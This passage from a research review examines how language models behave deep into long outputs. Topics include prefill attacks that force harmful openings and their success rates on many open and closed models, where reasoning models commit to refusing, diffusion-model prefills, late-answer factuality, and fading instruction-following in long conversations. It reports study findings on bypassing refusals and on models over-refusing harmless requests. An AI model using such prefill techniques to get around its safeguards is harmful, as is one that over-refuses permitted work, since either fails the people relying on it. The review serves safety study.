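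Zhang and colleagues also found a way to restore refusals. Chat software opens the model's turn with a marker, placed just before the first token of its answer. When they inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused at least 90% of the time at every depth. The marker puts the model back at the start of a response, where its training to refuse is strongest. The harmful text was still in the context, which was now slightly longer, so in this case neither the harmful text nor the length of the context had removed the model's ability to refuse.

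The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token, give similar evidence, but only when the software makes the model start a new turn. Zhang and colleagues compared activations from harmful and harmless answers at increasing depth in Llama-3.1-8B. As the answer grew, the two kinds became easier to tell apart at a re-inserted marker that starts a new turn, but harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written.

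Zhang and colleagues interpret this as growing awareness of harm. A simpler explanation is that a longer harmful answer contains more evidence of harm. Writing style could also have helped their classifier, because all the harmful answers it was trained on came from the altered GPT model, while the harmless ones came from elsewhere. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method also worked on text that Gemma-2-9B wrote itself. Checking the marker's activations as the answer progressed cut the success rate of a set of attacks on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%. Kwon's results are consistent with this too. A classifier reading Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at the end of the request rated the requests the model went on to answer just as harmful as those it refused.

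Three choices in the depth test affect its numbers. First, another model wrote the forced text, so the model under test had to continue in a style it might never have used. Second, a model that finished its paragraph and refused 60 tokens later would count as having failed to refuse. Third, searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses a model that drifts into vague or harmless content without announcing a refusal, and it can count a model as refusing when it apologises and then carries on. The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that this last problem may be large, because a grader that read for content judged 43% of their continuations at 40 tokens harmless. A low refusal rate in the depth test therefore does not imply a high rate of harmful answers.

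These tests all force the model to continue from a harmful opening, so they can't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. That also depends on how often a model starts a harmful answer by itself. With nothing forced, Llama-2-7B-Chat did so on almost none of the 330 requests. But when Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens, they got harmful answers from it to 54.9% of requests, still without forced text. Deeper training reduced this to 11.3%. Late refusals are also of limited use, because a model that stops at token 2,500 has already written a long stretch of harmful text.

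Newer open models have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests. With five tries per request, the most effective type of forced opening drew harmful answers to 74% of requests from GLM-4.7 and to more than 90% from Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Instruct. When success with any type of opening counted, the rate was close to 100% for almost every model, though it was 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. These figures count any success in many attempts, so they are higher than single-run rates and don't show that models have become worse since 2024. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

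The evidence on recent closed models is thinner. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most other measures of alignment. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefilled text, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes agent software. Outsiders can therefore no longer easily repeat Zhang and colleagues' test on these models. The restriction removes the simplest way to force a harmful opening, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would recover from one.

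### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token belongs to the reasoning and the answer may begin thousands of tokens later. A decision to refuse could form before the reasoning starts, during it, or when the answer begins.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to four open models. For each request they generated five reasoning traces, then five answers from each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed with each other much more than answers to the same request in general. So for many requests, whether the model would refuse was not yet determined when it began to reason.

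To find where the outcome becomes fixed, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model finish ten times from each cut. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because different reasoning had led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was mostly fixed within the first few sentences, and often after the first one. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

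Training may explain the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about its safety policies, whereas the Llama model learned by imitating the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 and had no documented safety training at that stage. Two models aren't enough to confirm this, and the requests may not be typical because they were chosen for their unstable outcomes.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) reports an even earlier failure. The study compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) with ordinary chat models from the same families, tracking an internal signal associated with refusal. The signals were similar while the models read a harmful request, but the distilled models' signal dropped at the first token of their reasoning. The gap widened by 189% on the researchers' scale in the 8B Llama model and 100% in the 14B Qwen model, but by only 20% in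 the 7B Qwen model.

When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with a single word related to safety, harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. They then trained a special token and placed it right after the request, where the reasoning begins, which cut the 8B model's rate to 2.2%. With a token trained the same way but placed before the request, the rate was 41.9%. The special token also raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model.

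However, a model can still refuse after a weak signal at the first token. Yang and colleagues found that most responses began with words such as "Okay" even when the model eventually refused. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a conflicting result on two of the same models. Their refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

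The two studies may have measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refused requests from a harmful set and answered requests from an ordinary one, so a high score could mean the model had detected a harmful subject, whether or not it was going to refuse. Yang and colleagues built their signal from the parts of the chat models that drive refusals. A model could detect harm throughout its reasoning and still be likely to comply from the first token. The sentence-by-sentence results of Yamaguchi and colleagues on the 8B model fit this explanation better than a late switch from refusing to complying. The end of the reasoning still matters, though, because harmful answers fell below 10% when Yin and colleagues disabled about 3% of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little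 or no collapse, and their scores sometimes rose towards the end.

Excessive caution can also grow during the reasoning. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for helpfulness or harm on a scale from 1 to 5. They tested two 7B models, DeepSeek-R1-7B and a version with added safety training. When the models ended up refusing harmless requests, average helpfulness began above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the reasoning. When the models ended up answering harmful requests, the average harm score rose from below 1.5 to above 4.

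Zhu and colleagues call this a snowball effect, in which a small error grows with every step. But they analysed only chains of reasoning that began well and ended badly, so the average had to get worse along the way. The gradual slope may also be misleading, because the average over many chains would decline smoothly even if each chain changed abruptly at a different point. Only a rate calculated at each position, over all chains, could show that later steps are riskier.

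It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps or hurts overall. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that an internal refusal signal in Qwen3-14B shrank as the reasoning grew longer. But Yamaguchi and colleagues point to earlier work in which more computation while answering made models more robust to attack. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, Qwen3-Next Thinking also resisted forced openings better than the non-reasoning version, although the two differ in their training as well. The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length, since extra tokens used to weigh the request are more likely to support a refusal than extra tokens used for something else.

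### When the first words written are not the first in the text

An ordinary language model writes its tokens in order, so it is impossible to tell whether early tokens matter because the model writes them first or because they are at the start of the text. Diffusion language models separate writing order from position because they start with an entirely blank response and fill it in over many steps, each of which can fill blanks anywhere in the text.

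Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Before the model began to write, they fixed a short phrase, either agreeing to a harmful request or refusing it, at a chosen place in a 128-token response. The phrase was there from the first step, so only its place in the text varied. The table gives the share of responses that a grader model labelled unsafe.

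| Place of the phrase | LLaDA aligned, agreeing phrase | Dream aligned, agreeing phrase | LLaDA base, refusing phrase | Dream base, refusing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

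The order in which text is written and its position in the response both matter. An agreeing phrase placed three-quarters of the way through the text raised LLaDA's unsafe responses from 1.3% to 29.7%, so text written early has an effect even far from the front. But the effect was much stronger at the front, and in the aligned Dream model it nearly disappeared from the halfway point on. Some of this decline might come from the short response length, because a phrase at the 75% mark leaves only about 30 tokens after it for harmful content.

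Wang and colleagues also let the model write normally but fixed a refusal word in place at a chosen step if the model already favoured that word somewhere in the text. In the base models, this made responses safer when done in the first few steps and had little effect after about the eighth. The aligned models often began to form a refusal even when they ended up complying. Refusal words appeared among LLaDA's predictions in 98% of its unsafe responses, but it wrote them into the text in only 4.1% of those responses, compared with 98% of safe ones.

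## Do accuracy and obedience to instructions fall towards the end of a long answer?

Most long answers are about harmless subjects, where the model has nothing to refuse and the risks are false statements and broken instructions. Both can become more common towards the end. In most tests, false statements increase only slightly, and the increase seems to depend more on what the model writes about last than on how much it has already written. Obedience to instructions can fall steeply, though the most detailed measurement covers one small model from 2024. These tests measure single responses, so they don't cover users disputing the facts or long conversations in which an instruction was given many turns earlier.

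### False claims in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models from 2024 summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The longer summaries could run to 30% of the source. A language model split each summary sentence into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scored each fact from 0 to 1 against every piece of the source, and the researchers kept the highest score. They then cut each summary into five parts of equal length and averaged the scores in each part.

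| Long summaries of Wikipedia text | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average over eight source lengths | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, average over eight source lengths | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7,000-token sources | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| The same, with each source summarised in pieces | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

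Llama's average score fell from each fifth of the summary to the next, most steeply at the end. The last fifth scored between 3.3 and 11.8 points below the average of the other four, depending on the length of the source. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end, but Mistral didn't. The size of the gap is uncertain, since for Llama with 7,000-token sources it was 7.5 points in one set of summaries and 10.3 in another.

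Llama's score seems to depend on how close the text is to the end of the summary, however long the summary is. A summary of a 1,000-token document has at most 300 tokens, and the score fell from 0.77 to 0.69 within it. Summaries of 8,000-token documents could run to 2,400 tokens, so their first fifth could be longer than an entire short summary, yet it scored 0.76. Distance from the start therefore can't be the main cause of the fall.

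The scoring could partly explain this fall. Summaries often end by drawing several points together, and a sentence that combines many parts of the source can score low without being false, because it is hard to match to any one part. When GPT-4 graded Llama's long summaries as a whole, it rated 79% to 87% of the content faithful, well above the scores in the table. Yang and colleagues also scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so they conclude that the late fall isn't simply a feature of summaries. But those summaries are lists of highlights, which have no closing paragraph.

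The researchers' preferred explanation for the late fall is attention. Llama gave the final sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral treated all three about equally. This compares only two models, so it is only a hint. The late fall is avoidable, though. When the software split the source into pieces, had Llama summarise each one and merged the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

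### Facts from memory

A model can also answer from memory, without a source text. Earlier studies disagree about whether errors increase in longer output. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites two that found more factual errors in later text and one that found no more errors in longer descriptions.

In one test, longer answers were less accurate. The researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, then checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if that failed, against Google results. The share of supported claims was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

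These averages cover whole answers, but they allow a rough estimate by position. If a longer biography starts out as accurate as a shorter one and makes claims at the same rate throughout, about 89.9% of claims in the second hundred words were correct, and about 89.4% in the next three hundred. The error rate would nearly double after the first hundred words and then stay almost level. A separate count by sentence also shows an early drop, with 97.1% of claims correct in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. This drop is unsurprising because biographies tend to open with the best-known facts.

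Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes.

- Early errors might lead to later ones. The researchers changed facts in the first sentence, which cut its accuracy to 83.0%, and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, slightly higher than without the change. An error did make the very next claim a little more likely to be wrong, but the effect faded at once.
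- The growing text might itself cause errors. GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on early life or personal life, whose length the researchers varied. Lengthening the section on early life from 100 to about 400 words moved the accuracy of the career section from 92.5% to 92.3%. With personal life first, accuracy rose slightly.
- The model might run out of facts it knows well. Here the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts, covering the same topics equally in both conditions. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

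The second test is the most direct evidence on output position, because the subject stays the same while its place in the answer changes. Position had almost no effect, at least for GPT-4o over a few hundred words, but it could still matter after several thousand tokens or in other models. The third test supports an explanation the researchers call "facts exhaustion", in which a long answer on a narrow subject forces the model to use details it is less reliable on, and those usually come last.

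Facts exhaustion explains the drop in scores at the end of summaries less well, because an 8,000-token document holds far more facts than a summary needs. The drop more likely comes from the summary's closing generalisations, or from the model relying on its own text instead of the source.

Descriptions of images provide another test of length against content. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied three older models that take both images and text, LLaVA v1.5, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4, on 500 photographs. They gave each object that a model mentioned a relative position score:

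score = (position of the object in the response) / (length of the response)

Each object was scored by how far through the description it was mentioned, so an object at token 150 of a 200-token description scores 0.75. Objects that weren't in the photograph tended to score high, meaning they appeared late. But when the researchers cropped the photograph to about a third of its area, invented objects appeared earlier. The same happened when they put two sentences of correct description in the prompt and asked for other details. Each further sentence moved the invented objects earlier. In both cases the model had fewer real objects left to describe, so it ran out of them sooner.

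Zheng and colleagues conclude that context matters and that length alone isn't the cause. Their score supports this only indirectly, because it measures where the invented objects appear, not what share of the objects at each position is invented. If cropping made errors more common everywhere, including at the start, the average score of the invented objects would also fall.

A model that has run out of reliable facts could say that it is unsure, or stop. These accuracy scores can't show whether models do either more often late in an answer, because they record only whether a claim has support. They also can't show dishonesty, because they don't measure what the model believes.

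### Instructions for particular parts of an answer

A tester can measure how obedience varies with position by attaching a rule to a particular place in the answer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an early example, the 2024 benchmark LongGenBench. Models had to write answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens made of similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week or a description of every floor of a skyscraper. Each prompt had seven requirements, such as mentioning a birthday in the entry for a certain date, and Llama-3.1-8B checked whether each required fact appeared in the right part.

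Obedience to instructions fell noticeably after 4,000 tokens and kept falling towards 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24.0% of the requirements. It wrote 94.3% of the requested parts, so missing parts probably explain only a few of its failures. At 32,000 tokens it wrote 66.2% of the parts, which makes it harder to separate disobeyed instructions from missing parts. About 45% of the long answers became repetitive.

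He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, extended the range to 500 sections and about 100,000 words. Some prompts set rules for chosen sections: start with a word beginning with a given letter, include a certain keyword, or follow a set theme. But the models, none newer than 2025, stopped much too early. Asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. A rule for section 80 reveals little about a model that stops at section seven. If the tester counts the rule as broken, the score mixes disobedience with stopping early. If the tester leaves it out, only the rare complete answers remain.

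### The word-replacement experiment

Kutomanov avoided this problem by having the model copy a text of known length, a meaningless stream of short nouns in lines of ten. A list of rules comes before the text. For example, "lake -> stone" means the model must write "stone" wherever the text has "lake". All other words must stay the same. No replacement word appears in the original text, so the rules can't interfere with each other, and a program can compute the one correct answer.

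The program then compares the model's answer with the correct one, line by line. Each place where a word should change is one trial, scored as right or wrong. For each trial, the program records the word's position in the answer and the rule's position in the list. In October 2026, Kutomanov published results from 642,430 trials across 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, with texts of 20 to 10,240 words and lists of 1 to 256 rules.

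A statistical model estimates the separate effect of each of these factors on the log-odds of a correct replacement, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the replacement is correct. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, 2.94 when p is 95% and 6.91 when p is 99.9%.

| Factor | Fitted effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Length of the text | None up to about 274 words, then −1.60 per doubling |
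| Position of the word in the answer | Little at first, then −2.67 per doubling |
| Share of words to replace | About −1 at one word in 16, −9.35 when every word changes |
| Number of rules | −0.43 per doubling |
| Place of the rule in the list | Almost none for the first eight rules, about −1 for rules 65 to 128 |

Length and position don't simply add up. If s is the position of a word and v the length of the text, their joint effect is

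L(s, v) = ½ × [a(s) + c(v) − √((a(s) − c(v))² + 35.5)]

with a(s) = 17.39 − 2.67 × log₂ s, and c(v) equal to 0 for texts up to 274 words and to −1.60 × log₂(v / 274) for longer ones. The formula is a smoothed version of the smaller of a(s) and c(v). In a long text, performance is lower from the first word, because of c(v). It stays near that level for a while, then falls once a(s) becomes the tighter limit, which in the longest texts happens around word 600. Deep in the answer, text length makes little difference.

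At the steepest rate of decline, the log-odds of success drop by 2.67 each time the position doubles. This divides the odds by about 14, so a success rate of 99.9% at one position becomes 98.6% at twice that position and 83% at four times. Kutomanov estimates that when few words need replacing, GPT-4o mini stays at 95% correct until about word 3,300.

However, part of this fall comes from answers in which the model skipped or merged lines and lost its place, or stopped before the end. This happened in 995 of the 2,958 answers, and Kutomanov counts every later replacement in them as wrong. Based on the published totals, those replacements make up about 28% of all trials. The position effect therefore combines forgetting a rule with losing one's place in a meaningless text, and models may lose their place less often in ordinary writing. The two seem to be separate failures, because the number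 of rules had no effect on how often the model lost its place or stopped early at a given text length and share of replaced words.

Collapse rose more steeply with length than a constant risk per line would predict. If that risk were small, each doubling of the text's length would add about 0.69 to the log-odds of collapse, but the measured increase was 2.40. Kutomanov concludes that the risk per line grows as the answer proceeds, because among collapsed answers, the odds that the model has already lost its place rise with position. But those odds would rise even at constant risk, because in every collapsed answer the model must have lost its place by the end. A better test would be the hazard, the share of still-intact answers that fail on each line, which can be calculated from the answers Kutomanov has published.

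The study's main result is an instruction capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, give or take about six rules. Kutomanov calculates this from the fitted log-odds, which are 18.81 under the lightest load and must stay at or above 4.97 for 95% correct across requests of varying difficulty. The log-odds can therefore fall by 13.84. Each added rule lowers them, partly by making the list longer and partly because of its own place in the list. They reach the limit at the 37th or 38th rule, or at about the 18th if every word in the text must change.

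GPT-4o mini's capacity of 38 rules is not the point at which a single replacement has a 95% chance of being right, as Kutomanov notes. The capacity calculation adds up the penalties for every rule's place in the list, while in the fitted model each replacement gets only the penalty for its own rule. By that model, a replacement under the last of 38 rules would be almost certain to be right at the lightest load, with log-odds of about 16. The lightest load is also impossible with so many rules, because it combines a short text with rare replacements. If only one word in 16 changes, 38 rules need at least 608 different words.

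The capacity is therefore an index for comparing models, but Kutomanov has measured it only for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. He sees no reason to assume that larger or newer models follow the same laws. The measurement would have cost about $6 at list prices, compared with an estimated $9,500 for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Requirements due at the end

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compared formatting rules that apply throughout an answer, such as a ban on commas, with rules that apply only at its end, such as a fixed closing phrase. Mittal tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B on 90 writing prompts, six for each of 15 kinds of rule, and used a program to check whether each answer obeyed. Mittal then added a second task to each prompt, such as a trivia question or an arithmetic problem.

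Without the second task, the models obeyed 86% to 89% of the rules. Adding it lowered this by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Obedience fell most for rules that applied at the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, obedience to the closing-phrase rule fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 in each of the other two models. Obedience to bans on particular words didn't fall in any model, and obedience to the ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek-V3.1, by 11 points. Each kind of rule had only six prompts, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

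Mittal suggests that the rule has lost influence by the end of the answer, after the model has written hundreds of tokens. But answers averaged 538 tokens without the arithmetic problem and 624 with it, and a difference of 86 tokens seems too small to explain a drop of 50 points.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts, which gave the closing-phrase rule with the first task, before the second. A model could reasonably end its essay with the phrase and then solve the arithmetic problem, and the program would mark the phrase as missing from the end. A ban on commas clearly applies throughout the answer, at every token. Two of the models kept to it as well as before, which is some evidence against a general loss of obedience over about 600 tokens.

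In a second version of the prompts, Mittal put the rule under a heading that marked it as important and added a reminder at the end. Obedience rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version also dropped the original writing task, which left the model with only one task and less reason to be unsure where its answer ended. The reminder may help, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### The rank of a rule in the prompt

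A rule's rank is its place in the list of instructions, which can differ from where it applies in the answer. The first rule in a prompt might concern the final paragraph, and in Kutomanov's test, the thirtieth rule might apply to the first word. In everyday prompts the two orders often match, because people tend to list requirements in the order they'll be needed.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a requirement's position in a list affects how well models follow it. It used 4,000 prompts for short business texts, each with 1 to 20 requirements. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following requirements near the start of the list (a primacy effect), while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better at following those near the end (a recency effect).

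The primacy effect may be partly an artefact. Only longer lists have requirements at the later ranks, and nearly all the models obeyed less well when a list had more than 15 requirements, so later ranks would look worse even if order made no difference. The recency effect is more convincing because this bias would make it look smaller. Purpura and colleagues also report that obedience in Claude and Gemini jumped at rank 19 and dropped sharply at rank 20, but only about 200 prompts had 20 requirements, so this could be chance.

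Whether a model does better on early or late instructions may not be fixed for a given model. Kutomanov cites earlier work in which models had to include a list of words in a text, and Llama-3-8B did better on words late in the list. In tests by Purpura and colleagues, the closely related Llama-3.1-8B did better on early rules. With GPT-4o mini, Kutomanov shuffled the list of rules to separate the effect of a rule's position from the difficulty of particular word pairs. The model did worst on the last rules, even though they were closest to the text it had to copy.

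## Do instructions given at the start survive a long conversation?

The rules in the last section had to hold for only one answer, but in a conversation, a rule from the system prompt or the first message has to hold across many answers, with the user's text in between. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that such a rule could fail quickly. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. To measure how well a chatbot was following its prompt at a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed test question and scored the reply with a short program. Because the question was the same at every round, harder questions couldn't explain a falling score.

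In 200 conversations between two chatbots, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less as the conversations went on, and so did GPT-3.5. The LLaMA model also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction. It had seen only replies that obeyed that instruction, not the instruction itself, so it was probably imitating the style of the surrounding text.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues instead blame attention decay, the drop in attention to the system prompt that they saw in LLaMA2-7B. They measured it in one part of that smaller model, over 12 conversations, and acknowledge showing only that the two declines occur together.

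Their remedy, split-softmax, makes the model attend more to the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is π, split-softmax changes it to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. When both methods lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by the same amount, split-softmax worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. It did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones. This doesn't fit the theory well, because a remedy for attention decay should help most when the decay has gone furthest.

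*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the prompt's influence more directly. Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen models two prompts that differed by, for example, one word, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal states t tokens into that text. Any difference had to come from the prompt. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference at token 1,000 would be about 20% to 28% of the difference at token 100, even though the prompt was still in the context.

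So a prompt's direct influence does fade, but Xiang also found that attention weights measure it poorly, because models give much of their attention to tokens that carry no information about the prompt. Boosting attention to the instruction tended to make models follow it better in conversations. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text, so the benefit came from the extra attention and not from cancelling the decay. The same could be true of split-softmax. The experiment also leaves out the effect of the model's own earlier answers, which can help an instruction survive. If a model has already answered in French ten times, those answers make another French answer more likely.

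### Fifty turns

*SEQUOR* tested instruction-following over 50 turns, counting each user message and its reply as one turn. Its 1,400 simulated conversations use rules that people had given to real chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns. A turn succeeds only if the reply follows every rule in force. The grader, GPT-oss-120B, judged 93.6% of test answers correctly. In most of its errors, it marked an answer that followed the rules as a violation, so the scores are probably a little low throughout.

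| Rules in force | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure for a single rule, a fall of more than 11%, seems to describe Gemini. The average model did much worse.

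Some of the 63% fall comes from the scoring, because a reply at turn 50 has to satisfy three rules and a reply at turn 1 has to satisfy only one. If a model independently obeyed each rule 85% of the time, it would satisfy all three in 61% of replies. But accuracy after the third rule was added was lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start. The added rules were closer to the current message, so distance from the instruction can't explain the difference.

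When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a new rule after forty turns. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after turn 1, which suggests the long history did reduce compliance somewhat. The software dropped the oldest text once a model's context window was full, so it may also have cut the original rule in some conversations. That can't explain the 27% fall in the last row, where users had given every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

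Training can prevent most of this decline, even if attention decay contributes to it. *When Instructions Change* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on simulated conversations in which the rules changed. Over 30 turns of *SEQUOR*, the original models lost 16 to 33 percentage points, while the trained ones lost 3.

The number of turns may matter less than what happens in them. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared a task given in one message with the same task followed by many turns in which the user confirmed that nothing had changed. The score fell from 0.778 to 0.734. When the user's intentions changed over the same number of turns, it fell to 0.469. Extra turns alone therefore account for about a seventh of that larger drop.

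Changing instructions can also cause the opposite failure, where a model keeps obeying a rule the user has withdrawn. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) points out that most tests of multi-turn obedience miss this because they score only the rules in force. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 88.7% of active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth, but it also acted on withdrawn rules in 11% of the turns after a change. The 240 conversations averaged only six turns, so the eighth-turn figure comes from the longer ones and may partly reflect how they differ from the rest.

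### Prohibitions and requirements

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether the kind of rule affects how well models keep following it in a long conversation. In each trial, a model helped engineers find out why a web service had timed out. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements: begin with a status label, include an incident number and end with an audit marker. The other five were prohibitions on bullet points, code blocks, headers, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked it against all eight rules. From turn 6, the user's other messages just asked the model to carry on.

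The experiment had three versions, or arms:

- In the first, the model had only the three tools it needed, so nothing but the conversation lengthened the context.
- In the second, the software added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total.
- In the third, it added 20 filler descriptions in the same format, with no cloud or security content.

Gamage ran the first two arms on 12 models in March and April 2026, with 30 trials for nearly every combination of model, arm and depth. The third arm covered two models. The published total of 4,416 trials matches the per-model counts only if it excludes the 360 filler trials.

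The table shows how often two of the models obeyed selected rules in the first arm.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, no first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
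| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, closing audit marker | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |

Every trial ran to its planned turn, so the fall in Mistral's obedience to the ban on bullet points can't be due to some conversations ending early. The particular rule seems to matter more than whether it is a prohibition or a requirement. Mistral's obedience fell sharply for only two of the five prohibitions and Qwen's for only one, while Qwen often left out the required closing marker. Bullet points are a natural choice in an incident summary, so a ban on them is probably harder to follow than a ban on the word "however". Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay with depth and requirements persist is broader than these figures support.

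The requirements also had an advantage because each time the model included the incident number, it left a copy in the conversation that served as a reminder. A reply that follows the ban on bullet points leaves no such reminder, and one that uses them becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from fading attention, and suggests testing models late in a conversation after replacing their earlier replies with perfectly obedient ones. *IHDec* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cases where the user asks for a format that the system prompt forbids, in which replies in the user's format build up in the history and weaken the system prompt's influence.

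Compliance did not decline in every model. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in 2 of 185 trials with the added tools and in none of 178 without them. For eight of the models, Gamage reports only the share of trials in which the summary broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25 of the first arm, that share rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% in Claude Sonnet 4, but fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial at every depth.

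### Tokens or turns

In a regression over 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure and the turn number did not (p = 0.78). Gamage attributes this to the volume of text. But contexts at turn 5 averaged 12,623 tokens with the added tools and 2,639 without them, so the token count largely reflects which arm a trial was in. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of added text from the effect of its content.

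The filler arm suggests that the tool descriptions caused failures mainly through their content, not their length. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filler caused only 38% of the extra failures that the tool descriptions caused, and in Llama 3.3 70B it caused none, even though it was over a quarter longer. Gamage did not test the filler on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the three models with the clearest problems. In Mistral, the tool descriptions cut obedience to the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 on, obedience was as high with them as without, or slightly higher. If length had caused Mistral's later decline, the extra 10,000 tokens should have made it worse.

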